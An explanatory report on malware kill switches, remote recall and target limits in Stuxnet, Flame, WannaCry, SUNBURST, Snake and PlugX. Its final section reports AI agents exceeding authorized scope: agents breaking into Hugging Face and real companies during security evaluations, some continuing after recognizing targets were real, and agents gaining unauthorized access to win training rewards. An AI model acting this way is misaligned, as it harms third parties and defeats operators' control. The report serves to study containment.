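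| Time limit | Renewals needed | Longest run without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day lifetime | 36 | 30 days |
| 90-day lifetime | 12 | 90 days |
| 180-day lifetime | 6 | 180 days |
| 365-day lifetime | 2 | 365 days |
| Kill date after three years | 0 | 1,095 days |

Each delivery also gives the victim another chance to notice something. Operators who depend on an unwitting contractor cannot be sure that he will visit the plant every month or bring the right USB stick.

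The known history of Stuxnet suggests that its makers could not have kept up a monthly schedule. Symantec traced new infections of the five organizations Stuxnet targeted to June and July 2009, and then to March, April and May 2010. The gap between the two waves, from July 19, 2009, to March 23, 2010, lasted 247 days. With a 30-day lifetime, every copy from the first wave could have removed itself long before the second wave arrived. Even a 180-day lifetime would have run out during the gap. This history is incomplete, since Symantec believes that at least one more version existed.

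The attack was also too slow for a short lifetime. Stuxnet 1.x needed almost 13 days of observation before its first attack and nearly 27 more before its second. If the code on the controller had stopped after 30 days, it would have raised the motors' speed once, for fifteen minutes, and never reached the attack that slowed them down. In version 0.5, the wait before the valve attack could last about 30 days.

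The makers could also have limited the sabotage without relying on a correct calendar or a delivery. The code on the controller already counted reports from the motors to decide when to attack. It could also have counted its own attacks and stopped after the tenth, which would have come about eight and a half months after infection if the motors ran normally.

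## Self-removal and remote recall

Stuxnet stayed on infected computers after its kill date, which stopped some of its code but deleted none. Removal requires a self-removal module, which deletes the malware and its traces from an infected machine. Duqu removed itself when its default lifetime ran out. Operators can also order removal remotely, recalling malware they have already released. Stuxnet contained code for removing itself, but there is no public evidence that anyone ran it. Flame's operators attempted a recall in May and June 2012. Researchers captured the order and later examined servers that the operators had used.

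### Stuxnet's uninstall routine

Stuxnet 1.x kept most of its code in one large file with numbered functions called exports. Symantec found that export 18 uninstalled the worm, and that export 4 prepared for the removal and then called export 18. Export 18 deleted six files: the false Step 7 library, two drivers, the main program, the settings and a small data file. It had to delete the drivers because one of them restarted the worm whenever Windows started, and Stuxnet also used its drivers to restore any of its files that somebody had removed.

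The worm left code and data in several other places:

| Place | What Stuxnet left there | On Symantec's deletion list? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows folders | Main program, drivers, settings, data file | Yes |
| Windows folders | Log of the Step 7 projects it had found | No |
| Step 7 software | False library file | Yes |
| Step 7 project folders | Encrypted copy of the worm and code to load it | No |
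| WinCC database computers | Another copy and altered database code | No |
| Removable drives | Copy of the worm | No, though a setting could make the worm clean drives |
| Controllers | Attack code and altered program blocks | No |

The copies in project folders were the most serious omission. Until the kill date, an engineer who opened an infected project on a cleaned computer could have reinstalled the worm. Stuxnet could also infect projects inside zip archives, which engineers may keep for years.

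The routine might also have broken Step 7, the engineering software. Stuxnet renamed the original library when it installed its false one, and Symantec does not mention the routine restoring the original name. If the routine did not do so, Step 7 would have lost the file it needed to communicate with controllers, and an engineer would soon have noticed.

Nothing published shows that the operators used the removal routine. Their servers could send any program to an infected computer, and such a program could presumably have started the removal, but Symantec had seen no programs from the operators by the time of its 2011 dossier. The operators could still have cleaned a few computers unnoticed, because a successful removal leaves little to find.

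The worm's operators clearly did not carry out a successful general recall, since the worm was still widespread months after its discovery. They may have had little time to attempt one. Symantec was monitoring traffic to the worm's servers within five weeks of the first report, and the two known server addresses later stopped leading to the operators.

### What would have stayed on the controller

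Stuxnet's uninstall routine, which deleted files on Windows, would not have cleaned an infected PLC, because the controller ran its altered program without the computer. Stuxnet had added its own blocks of code, put instructions at the start of two of the plant's blocks, and replaced the standard block that received data from the motors. One of the altered blocks stopped the plant's own code from running during an attack, which Symantec warns could have prevented a safe shutdown.

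However, the routine would have removed the false library, which hid the added code from engineers and, during an attack, sent recorded motor speeds to the monitoring software. With the original library restored, engineers could have seen the altered blocks and the true speeds. The sabotage would have continued, but the plant would have had a much better chance of finding it.

Stuxnet's makers already had most of what they needed to clean infected controllers. Stuxnet kept the original version of the replaced block on the controller under another name. Its false library could also produce clean copies of the two altered blocks, which it returned when an engineer tried to read them. Symantec found that a request to delete certain configuration data "may result in PLC disinfection." All this code was in the library that export 18 deleted, so the operators would have had to run the cleanup before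 deleting the library, from a computer still connected to the controller.

### How Flame received its removal order

Infected machines regularly asked Flame's servers for instructions, so its operators had a way to recall it. Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* (2012) describes the software on those servers, and Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* (2012) describes how infected machines found them. Together they show how a machine fetched its own uninstaller:

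1. Flame tested the internet connection by contacting websites of Microsoft and Verisign.
2. It then tried to reach a command-and-control server. A typical copy had about ten domain names to try, five from its default settings and the rest from a list that the operators could update.
3. It sent a request called GET_NEWS, and the server looked in a folder named "news" for files meant for that machine.
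4. The server sent browse32.ocx, the module that removed Flame.

To prepare an order, the operators uploaded an archive to the server and put the intended machine and a priority in the file's name. The priority set the sequence of tasks, so they could collect all of a machine's data before removing Flame. On one server, Kaspersky found a script dated May 14, 2012, that sent a module called SHREDER to any machine with no other files waiting. Kaspersky identifies SHREDER as the removal program that Symantec had described.

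The module had a list of more than 160 files and four folders to delete, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command*. It then overwrote the disk with random characters so that nobody could obtain information about the infection, according to Symantec's description, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Flame Creators Triggered 'Suicide Function' In Attempt To Hide Its Tracks*. The overwriting destroyed data that ordinary deletion would have left, because Windows normally just marks a deleted file's space as free, and an investigator can often recover the contents until something else uses that space.

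Flame already had a component named SUICIDE that did much the same thing. Symantec said it did not know why the operators sent a new module instead. They may have wanted to use the same up-to-date list on every machine, whichever version of Flame it had, but nobody outside the operation has confirmed this. Some later accounts say the operators sent SUICIDE itself, which contradicts Symantec's analysis of the file it captured.

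### The order came before the exposure

Early press reports described the recall as a reaction to publicity. The dates show that the operators started sooner:

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 9 | The makers build the latest known version of browse32.ocx |
| About May 12 | Kaspersky connects an infected test machine to the internet, and it contacts Flame's servers |
| May 14 | The operators revise a server script to send the removal module by default |
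| May 18 | They set up a server to deliver the module |
| May 28 | Kaspersky and the CrySyS Lab in Budapest announce the discovery of Flame, and hours later its servers stop responding |
| June 2 | Some of Flame's domain names move from a server in the Netherlands to one in Germany |
| June 3 | The German server goes offline |

*Coders Behind the Flame Malware Left Incriminating Clues on Control Servers* (Zetter, 2012) reports that an infected machine contacted the May 18 server within five hours and that the server ran for only about a week. The server had therefore probably finished its work before the public knew of Flame. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky told Zetter that the operators might have noticed his company's test machine. This could explain the new server, but not the version of the module that the makers had built about three days earlier. They may have had another warning, or prepared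 the module in advance without knowing when they would need it.

The recall continued after the exposure. IT World Canada reported that, late in the week before Symantec described the order, the operators sent browse32.ocx through servers they still controlled. By then they had lost many of their usual routes to infected machines.

### How many machines the order reached

Symantec told Zetter that the May 18 server communicated with a few hundred infected machines. Another server received connections from 5,377 IP addresses over a similar period, between March 25 and April 2. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because several machines can share an IP address and a single machine can use more than one. But the removal server seems to have reached far fewer victims than an ordinary Flame server could.

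When Kaspersky announced Flame in May, it estimated that about 1,000 machines were infected, according to Zetter. In September it raised the total to more than 10,000 based on the server logs, and it later put the number at about 5,000 to 6,000. If "a few hundred" means 300, this server reached 3 to 6 percent of the victims, going by the two later estimates. It probably reached a larger share of active infections, because the totals cover several years and some victims must have been free of Flame by May 2012. Other servers also sent the module, and nobody outside the operation knows how many machines they reached.

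In early June, Kaspersky and its partners redirected 28 of Flame's domain names to a sinkhole, and infected machines kept contacting it. Most infections had already disappeared by then. Kaspersky attributed this to antivirus software, although machines that had run the removal command would also have stopped making contact. The sinkhole also made a recall harder, because it could not send the uninstaller to the infected machines that contacted it.

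Three of these machines, in Lebanon, Iraq and Iran, changed to a different version of Flame while Kaspersky was watching. Two of them received a higher-numbered version, even though the operators were supposedly removing Flame at the time. Kaspersky concluded that either some unknown servers were still working or Flame had another way to update itself.

The order also failed to keep Flame from researchers. Symantec captured it on honeypots, machines that researchers leave exposed to malware in order to observe it. The Chinese security company Antiy Labs had samples of Flame by May 28, according to its *Analysis Report on Flame Worm Samples* (2012), and went on to collect six variants of the main file. It also obtained two different copies of browse32.ocx. In *Flame 2.0*, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler (2019) called the removal module a clumsy way to end an operation, because researchers learned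 from its deletion list which components and folders to look for.

That list also omitted some of what the operators had installed. A related spying program, which Kaspersky named miniFlame, could run alongside Flame or by itself and gave its operators direct access to a machine. Kaspersky found that browse32.ocx did not remove it. Kaspersky received reports of miniFlame infections from 15 machines, four of which had previously had Flame. Between May 28 and the end of September, miniFlame made almost 14,000 connections to Kaspersky's sinkhole from about 90 IP addresses. The operators may have forgotten it or left it on purpose to keep access to their most important targets.

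### Limiting harm or destroying evidence

Removing malware can limit harm by ending the spying or sabotage and by preventing anyone else from taking over the program. It can also destroy evidence of what the malware did and who sent it. Operators may delete malware for either or both reasons, so the deletion alone does not show what they wanted.

The rest of the Flame record suggests that the operators removed it mainly to destroy evidence. Deleting Flame's files was enough to stop it from running, so overwriting the disk did not make the victim any safer, but it did prevent investigators from recovering the files. It would also be strange to remove Flame but leave miniFlame if the operators wanted to end the intrusion.

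The operators also tried to erase the traces on their own servers. One script turned off logging and overwrote the existing logs. It was then supposed to delete itself, but it contained the wrong file name, so it stayed on the disk, where Kaspersky found it. A scheduled cleanup of temporary files never ran because a folder name was wrong. While changing settings on the server they had used in March, the operators locked themselves out, leaving behind the connection logs and about 5.5 gigabytes of encrypted data stolen from victims. Much of what researchers know about the operation comes from these mistakes, including the nicknames of four programmers and the fact that work on the servers began in December 2006.

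Whatever its motive, the recall did end Flame's spying on the machines that carried it out. Antiy reports that Flame also checked each system it infected and uninstalled itself if the system was not a target. Like Stuxnet's target checks, this limited the harm to bystanders but also left fewer places where somebody might discover the malware.

The two purposes can conflict. A victim of spying needs to know which documents the spies took, which passwords to change and which other machines to examine. Flame's removal module destroyed much of that information. The servers were little help, because the operators collected stolen files every 30 minutes and deleted the server copies, and only they could decrypt what remained. A recall meant to help the victims would have left a notice and a record of what Flame had copied, but the operators could hardly have left these without revealing the operation.

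A complete cleanup also removes anything that could protect the machine from reinfection. Stuxnet exited if it found a certain number in the Windows registry, so an uninstaller could have prevented reinfection by writing that number there. But an investigator could then have used the number to identify former victims.

### The later version of Flame

For several years, researchers thought Flame had ended in 2012. In April 2019, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler of the security company Chronicle reported that its makers had rebuilt it. Most Flame files carried false creation dates, but some contained code from PuTTY, a common program for remote connections, which recorded when it was compiled. Most of these dates fell between October 2009 and August 2011, but a few were from February and March 2014, almost two years after the recall.

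A date of this kind shows only the earliest time the makers could have built the file. Guerrero-Saade and Cutler estimated that the new version was in use between 2014 and 2016. ITPro's *Complex Flame malware 'faked its own death'* reports that samples had reached VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by October 2016. The new version clearly builds on the old code, which is strong evidence that Flame's makers, or somebody with their source code, returned to it. How widely they used the new version is unknown.

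The makers also protected the later version of Flame better against analysis. The first version hid its modules with a simple method that researchers could undo. The later one encrypted them, and its operators had to supply the key when they started the program, so Guerrero-Saade and Cutler could not read the modules or determine most of what they did.

Nobody has shown that the recall was a deliberate deception, although the headline's claim that Flame faked its own death implies one. The operators may have meant to abandon Flame in 2012 and changed their minds later. The recall still helped them because researchers stopped looking for Flame. A recall removes copies from victims' machines but leaves the source code with its makers, so it cannot show that they have given up the ability to spy in the same way.

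### What a recall needs

To limit harm, a recall has to reach every copy of the malware, and each copy has to obey the order completely. Nobody may then restore the malware from a backup. Failures at each stage add up. If *a* is the share of copies that receive the order, *b* the share of those that delete themselves completely, and *c* the share of those that never return, the recall permanently removes

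a × b × c

of the copies. Suppose that there are 10,000 copies and each share is 90 percent. The recall then removes 7,290 copies and leaves 2,710. Even if each share is 99 percent, 297 copies remain. If the malware is a worm and each surviving copy leads to three new infections, three further generations bring the total to 11,880, more than before the recall.

Reaching every copy is hardest behind an air gap, but Flame shows that it is difficult even on machines with an internet connection. A laptop that stayed switched off for a week could have missed the May 18 server. If operators lose a domain name, they also lose contact with every machine that has no other working address. Flame's list of about ten domain names made this less likely, but its operators lost many of them at once.

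Stuxnet's way of passing updates between computers could have carried a removal order to machines with no internet connection, as long as one infected computer on the same network received it. But a computer that removed the worm immediately could no longer have passed the order on, and a neighbor that still had the worm could have reinfected it. The order would have needed a delay, so that it could spread through the network before any computer acted on it.

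Whether a remote removal order works depends on the quality of the uninstaller and on who is allowed to send the order. Export 18 and browse32.ocx both left something behind because their deletion lists omitted it. Zetter reports that Flame's designers tried to prevent anyone who captured a server from sending arbitrary commands to infected machines. This is sensible protection against criminals and rival spies, but it can also stop defenders or police who seize a server from sending a removal order.

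Operators cannot control stored copies of their malware. A company may restore an infected disk image months later, someone may plug in an old USB stick, and researchers keep samples permanently. The operators can make these copies harmless only by building in a limit beforehand, such as a date the malware checks when it starts.

Confirming removal is difficult because a cleaned machine and an unreachable one both stop connecting to the server. An uninstaller could send a last message before it deletes itself, but the deletion could still fail. The message also wouldn't reveal copies the operators had never known about. They would need an independent count of infected machines, and for Flame the best public counts came from sinkholes run by its opponents.

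A default lifetime makes up for some of these failures because it requires no order. If the malware stores the date of infection, even a copy restored from an old backup may already have expired.

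## Switches used by defenders, and code reused without its limits

Flame's operators could remove it remotely because infected machines obeyed orders from its servers. Unless malware can verify who sent an order or a kill switch signal, anyone who learns to imitate it can use it too. Defenders have stopped several programs this way, at least once by accident.

### A registry value that anyone could write

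Stuxnet's installer exited if it found the number 19790509 in the Windows registry, no matter who had put it there. Once Symantec had published the number, any administrator could add it to a clean computer's registry to keep the worm off, but this would not stop a copy that was already installed.

Symantec describes the number as either an infection marker or a "do not infect" marker. Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier's blog, describes it as an infection marker, used by new copies of the worm to recognize a computer that was already infected. A "do not infect" marker seems more likely, because the installer checked for the number before comparing its own version with the one on the disk. That comparison would have had little purpose if the first check already stopped installation on every infected computer.

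The number also looks like a date, May 9, 1979. On that day a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Iranian Jew, and some people took the number as a sign that Israel had written the worm. Symantec mentioned the execution but said the number could be random, a birthday or an arbitrary date. It cautioned against drawing conclusions about who was responsible, because attackers would want to implicate somebody else. Schneier on Security objected that many other things had happened that day.

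### WannaCry's unregistered domain

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world on May 12, 2017, and disrupted hospitals across Britain. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to connect to a long, random-looking domain name that nobody had registered. It exited if the connection succeeded and otherwise went ahead with the attack.

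Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, described what happened next in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his MalwareTech blog. In the previous year he had registered several thousand domains used by malware, usually to direct them to a sinkhole and count the infected machines. He obtained a sample of WannaCry that afternoon, saw it look up the domain, and registered the domain at once.

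At first nobody understood what registering the domain had done. A researcher at another company could not get the same sample to do anything. One of Hutchins's employees read the code and concluded that the registration had triggered the encryption, while a researcher at the security company Proofpoint concluded that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins settled the question with a test. He ran WannaCry on a machine that could reach the domain, and nothing happened. When he changed the machine's settings so that the connection would fail and ran the program again, it encrypted the machine.

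The second run on Hutchins's test machine also shows that the registration could not protect a computer that was unable to reach the domain, whether because it was on an isolated network or because a firewall blocked the domain. An administrator who blocked the domain because malware was contacting it would have removed the protection. DomainTools (2017), a company that tracks domain registrations, called the situation upside-down, because owners should have wanted their devices to reach this address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure nobody mistook Hutchins's servers for the criminals' own.

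Registering the domain also did not decrypt files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it stopped only the versions that checked that domain. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Three days after the outbreak, *WannaCry* (2017), from the Israeli security company Check Point, reported a new sample with a different domain. Check Point registered the new domain too and saw about one connection a second. By May 17, DomainTools was describing versions with no such check.

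It is disputed whether WannaCry's makers meant the check as a kill switch. One theory is that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control. Hutchins came to believe that it was a "badly thought out" defense against analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, a closed test environment that answers every request with an address of its own. An unregistered domain should give no answer, so an answer suggests that somebody is studying the program. A criminal program called Necurs tested for this more carefully, looking up five random domains and exiting only if all five returned the same address. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so every copy that could reach it after the registration behaved as if it were in a sandbox.

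In *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, Grooten (2017) doubted both explanations. Researchers routinely register such domains, so the makers should have expected somebody to do it quickly, and there were better ways to build either a kill switch or a sandbox test. He also rejected the suggestion that Hutchins had planted the switch himself, because somebody else would soon have registered the domain. Grooten's objection is weaker if the makers were careless. Their intention did not affect the result, because WannaCry had no way to check who had registered the domain.

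### SUNBURST's waiting period and target selection

SUNBURST was a backdoor, or hidden means of access, that intruders placed in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program. SolarWinds, the company that makes Orion, signed and published the updates between March and May 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received one, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). The security company FireEye exposed the campaign that December and now attributes it to APT29, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

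The SUNBURST backdoor first checked that it was running inside Orion. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, explain that it then did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold chosen at random. It then checked that the computer belonged to a centrally managed Windows network, and exited if the network's name contained any of 15 terms, such as "solarwinds", "test" and "dev.local". Eckels and colleagues suspect that these terms matched SolarWinds's own internal networks. SUNBURST also paused while certain analysis or security programs were running.

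These checks helped to hide the backdoor, which went undetected for about seven months, but they would have excluded few ordinary customers. The operators did most of the selection by hand. SUNBURST regularly looked up addresses under a domain they controlled, and at first each lookup contained the name of the victim's network in encoded form. The operators could read the name, decide whether the victim interested them and give their decision in the reply:

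| Reply from the operators | Effect on SUNBURST |
|---|---|
| An address in one of several "continue" ranges | It became active, or stayed active |
| An address in one of three of those ranges, then the name of another server | It contacted that server for detailed commands |
| An address in a "return" range | It went back to waiting |
| An address in a "stop" range | It shut down and recorded that it must not run again |

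In most cases the operators never activated the backdoor, and they disabled it on networks they did not want. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said the campaign had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Together these are well under one percent of the organizations that may have received the update.

This was hybrid control, in Raymond and colleagues' terms, because the malware collected information and people outside made the decision. The operators could judge each victim without writing a complete target fingerprint in advance, but the method could not have worked behind an air gap. Thousands of organizations also had to find out whether the intruders had chosen them. An organization that found SUNBURST disabled could not be sure it had escaped, because the operators might have finished their work before turning the malware off.

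### How defenders used the stop addresses

The "stop" reply carried no proof of who had sent it. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), published on December 13, listed the address ranges that would shut SUNBURST down. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, the domain's registrar, to take over the domain and send the stop reply.

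They chose the address 20.140.0.1, according to iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'*. It belongs to a block of 131,072 addresses assigned to Microsoft, all of which were on the stop list. Eckels and colleagues think the backdoor's makers probably chose the ranges on the list to avoid discovery by security researchers. If so, a check meant to hide the backdoor from Microsoft gave the company a way to turn it off.

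The reply reached only copies of SUNBURST that were still looking up the domain, and it did not remove intruders who had another way in. KrebsOnSecurity quotes FireEye's warning that, in the intrusions it had seen, the intruders had quickly set up other ways in. FireEye had found that they preferred to use legitimate passwords and often removed their backdoors once they had normal remote access. The kill switch therefore worked better on networks the intruders had ignored than on those they had selected. The disabled state was also only a setting in a file, so an intruder with other access to the computer could have changed it back.

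### Official removals of Snake and PlugX

Hutchins and Microsoft answered requests that infected machines sent to them. In two later cases, the authorities sent commands that erased malware from other people's computers. The American authorities obtained search warrants to do this.

In May 2023 the FBI acted against Snake, a spying program that had run for almost twenty years. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, FBI agent Taylor Forry attributes Snake to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, and says the unit began developing it in late 2003. Infected computers relayed stolen files from one machine to the next on the way to Russia. According to the Justice Department, the operators had taken documents from hundreds of computer systems in at least 50 countries.

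American judges can usually authorize searches only in their own district. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorize a remote search of computers that hackers have damaged, if the computers are in five or more districts. The FBI's application named eight computers in five districts, in Oregon, South Carolina, Georgia, Connecticut and California. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Search and Seizure Warrant* (2023) allowed agents to send commands that would stop Snake by overwriting vital parts of it, without affecting legitimate files.

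An outsider could not command Snake just by buying a domain. Forry explains that Snake encrypted its messages, used custom protocols, and could complete a session only with another computer that had Snake. The FBI therefore had to imitate such a computer. It studied some infected machines with their owners' consent and learned to decrypt Snake's traffic. Its tool, PERSEUS, opened a session with each copy and sent commands that made Snake disable itself. The secret protocol delayed the FBI for years but did not keep it out, because it had copies of the program and enough time.

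The operation did not repair the weaknesses that had let Snake in or look for other malware. Snake's operators often installed a keylogger, so they could have returned with stolen passwords. Forry reports that they could restore Snake this way after a victim had tried to remove it. For computers outside the United States, the FBI notified local authorities and gave them guidance.

The removal of PlugX, a spying program, was much larger. Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government, had used its own version since at least 2014. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected machines, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reports. PlugX already had a command for deleting itself, and SecurityWeek reports that the authorities used it. The command deleted the program's files, stopped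 the program and then removed it.

The FBI tested the commands to confirm that they worked and did not disturb legitimate functions or collect file contents. From August 2024 it obtained nine warrants from the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. According to the Justice Department, the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The warrant for Snake had to be carried out within 14 days. If the same limit applied to the PlugX warrants, it would explain why the FBI needed a series of them to reach machines that came online at different times. The operation's French partners were the Paris prosecutor's cyber division and a cyber unit of the Gendarmerie.

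These computers could catch PlugX again after the deletion if they still had the same weaknesses, so the FBI advised people to use antivirus software and install updates. It notified the computers' owners through internet providers.

### The designer's dilemma

Malware designers can keep strangers from using a kill switch by requiring a digital signature on the stop order. The makers sign the order with a private key, and the malware carries a matching public key that can verify signatures but not produce them. Defenders who captured the program, the domain and the server would still be unable to issue a valid order.

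The same protection excludes anyone who needs to stop the malware in an emergency. If WannaCry had required a signature, Hutchins could still have counted its victims, but he couldn't have prevented new ones. Everyone would have depended on the makers to stop it. Makers may have lost the private key, may not know that anything has gone wrong, or may not care. A government also has a reason to stay silent, because a valid signature would prove that the order came from whoever controlled the malware, and governments rarely admit to controlling malware.

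Whether a kill switch is open to anyone or needs a signed order affects whom a mistake harms. If a stranger uses an open switch to stop a spying program, the operators lose access, but the owners of the infected computers lose nothing. Those owners bear the damage when a destructive worm has a signed switch that no outsider can use. Bystanders are therefore better off if anyone can send the stop order, provided that every other command needs a signature. A designer is unlikely to choose this arrangement, because the target could send the order too.

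Part of the conflict is about timing. The makers need to keep opponents away from the switch while an operation is secret, and have less reason to once it is over. Riordan and Schneier's hash test could serve both periods. The makers would choose a secret phrase, S, and store only its hash, M = H(S), in the malware. The malware would stop whenever it received a text *x* for which

H(x) = M.

At first, only the makers could stop the malware. If the operation went wrong, they could publish the phrase S, and then any network administrator could stop it too. The phrase would give nobody any other power over the infected machines. The makers could also leave the phrase with a third party in case they were unable or unwilling to act. None of the programs described here is known to have had such a switch. The switch would still need a way to reach each copy of the malware, and it would depend on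 someone being willing to publish the phrase.

### EternalBlue without its limits

Each of these limits is part of a particular program, and someone who copies code from that program can leave the limits out. Some parts never contained any. The clearest case is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. An exploit gets code onto a computer but does not determine which computers to attack, what to do there or when to stop. Any rules the National Security Agency had for those decisions were in its other software or its procedures, which would not have restrained anyone else who obtained the exploit.

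The Shadow Brokers, the group whose leak also mentioned fast16, published the EternalBlue exploit in April 2017. WannaCry was using it within a month. Hutchins noticed the connection when his WannaCry sample began contacting random addresses through the file-sharing port, which reminded him of the leak. NotPetya used the same exploit 46 days after the WannaCry outbreak. Rovner wrote that August only that the tools might have been stolen from the NSA.

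WannaCry and NotPetya shared an exploit for entering computers but had different stop conditions. Hutchins's domain had no effect on NotPetya because only WannaCry's code checked for it, while NotPetya looked for a file on the local disk. Microsoft's patch blocked the exploit itself. The company had released it in March 2017 and extended it to Windows XP and other unsupported systems during the WannaCry outbreak, but NotPetya could still enter a patched computer with a stolen password.

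The reuse of EternalBlue is consistent with Aitel's point about the lack of a second Stuxnet. Stuxnet's payload was written for one arrangement of motors and valves, so a thief would have had to rebuild most of it, whereas an exploit for a common Windows service is useful against almost anyone. A target fingerprint or encryption can make a payload hard to reuse, but whoever captures the code can still use the exploit.

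Such parts can also pass from criminals to states. Zlob, an ordinary criminal program, was exploiting the shortcut flaw in November 2008, before the flaw helped Stuxnet spread in 2010. Symantec recognized the connection only after finding that Stuxnet used the flaw.

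## Keeping AI agents to authorized targets

Stuxnet's makers wrote every action it could take against a plant into its code before releasing it, and its target check only determined whether those actions would run. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its actions as it goes and using tools to take them. Its operator gives it a goal and describes its authorized scope, which is the set of systems and actions the operator permits. The agent has to interpret that description for each computer it reaches, and it may then choose an action that nobody listed.

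Stuxnet took a fixed action when a fixed condition was met, while an agent interprets the condition and devises the action. An agent can leave its scope because the scope was described ambiguously, because it is wrong about which system it has reached, or because it knowingly does something the operator has not permitted. Stuxnet could only be wrong about the system, by attacking a plant that happened to pass its checks. If no controller matched, its sabotage code did nothing, whereas an agent with no permitted way to finish its task may look for one that isn't permitted.

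LameHug, a spying program emailed to Ukrainian officials, falls between the two. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The program sent prewritten requests to a language model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model returned Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and LameHug ran them. Its makers had fixed the goals and left only the exact commands to the model, so LameHug had much less freedom than an agent.

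CERT-UA's account of LameHug mentions no target fingerprint, kill date or other built-in limit. The operators selected targets by choosing whom to email. LameHug was accidentally limited because it relied on a model that someone else hosted. The host could have disabled the malware by cutting off access, and on an air-gapped machine it would have received no commands from the model.

### Three places for a target limit

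An operator can limit an agent's targets in its instructions, for example by listing the servers it may test. A developer can train the model to stay within its scope and to stop when in doubt. Either can also enforce the limit outside the agent, with a network allowlist that blocks traffic to unlisted addresses or with credentials that work only on named systems.

Instructions are the easiest to change, but they work only if the agent interprets them as the operator meant and then follows them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with agents that had the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding product. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the scope to less than one percent of its previous level. OpenAI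 calls the result preliminary, and because it changed the instructions and the software together, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the instructions.

Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small if a developer runs many agents. Suppose that one run in ten leaves its scope without such instructions and one in a thousand with them. In 10,000 runs, about ten agents would still leave their scope. If the runs are independent, the chance that none would is

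(1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000.

Training can cover cases that nobody described, because a model applies what it has learned to new situations. During training, a developer scores the model's attempts at tasks, and high scores make the behavior behind them more likely. Scoring can also weaken a limit if attempts that break it score well. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a hidden software library, gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive score. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but its interface had no function for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, such out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on.

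A limit outside the agent does not depend on the agent's understanding or its willingness to obey. Let S be the systems the operator has authorized and R the systems the agent can reach. If

R ⊆ S,

meaning that every system in R is also in S, the agent cannot touch an unauthorized system, whatever it concludes about its task. The difficulty is knowing what R contains. It includes systems that the agent can reach through other machines, and it grows if somebody changes a network setting or the agent finds a flaw.

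An allowlist also restricts destinations more easily than actions. An operator might allow a code-sharing site so the agent can download tools. Without a further control, the agent could also open accounts there and propose changes to other people's software.

Credentials that work only on named systems are the closest counterpart to environmental keying. At Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents obtained temporary credentials for a single server. These credentials let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for a wider inventory and for stored secrets. Other agents got much further with different credentials, some of which they had found exposed on the public internet. Restricting the credentials an operator gives an agent is only a partial limit, because the agent can search for others, whereas Gauss had no ability to search for another key to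 its payload.

### Mistakes about which systems were real

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

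The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where Claude could look for the information. The testing company Irregular supplied the environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access, and neither company knew.

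The false statement in the prompt made the mistake easy. If an agent has no internet access, every system it can reach must belong to the exercise. Realistic details were weak evidence against this, because test designers often include them on purpose. But three different models had made the break-ins, and they acted differently once there were signs that the targets were real. (What an agent "recognized" or "believed" here is what investigators found in the reasoning that the model wrote out as it worked.)

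Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was the model in four of the six runs. The fictional company in its exercise shared its name with a real website's domain. When the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, taking credentials and accessing several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop the attack in any of the four, and Anthropic does not say what ended these runs.

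Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Early in the run it had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's scanner, and the agent used credentials from that scanner to enter more of that company's systems. PyPI's security measures removed the package after about an hour.

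An internal research model, the newest of the three, also failed to reach its fictional target and broke into a company's application on the internet. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

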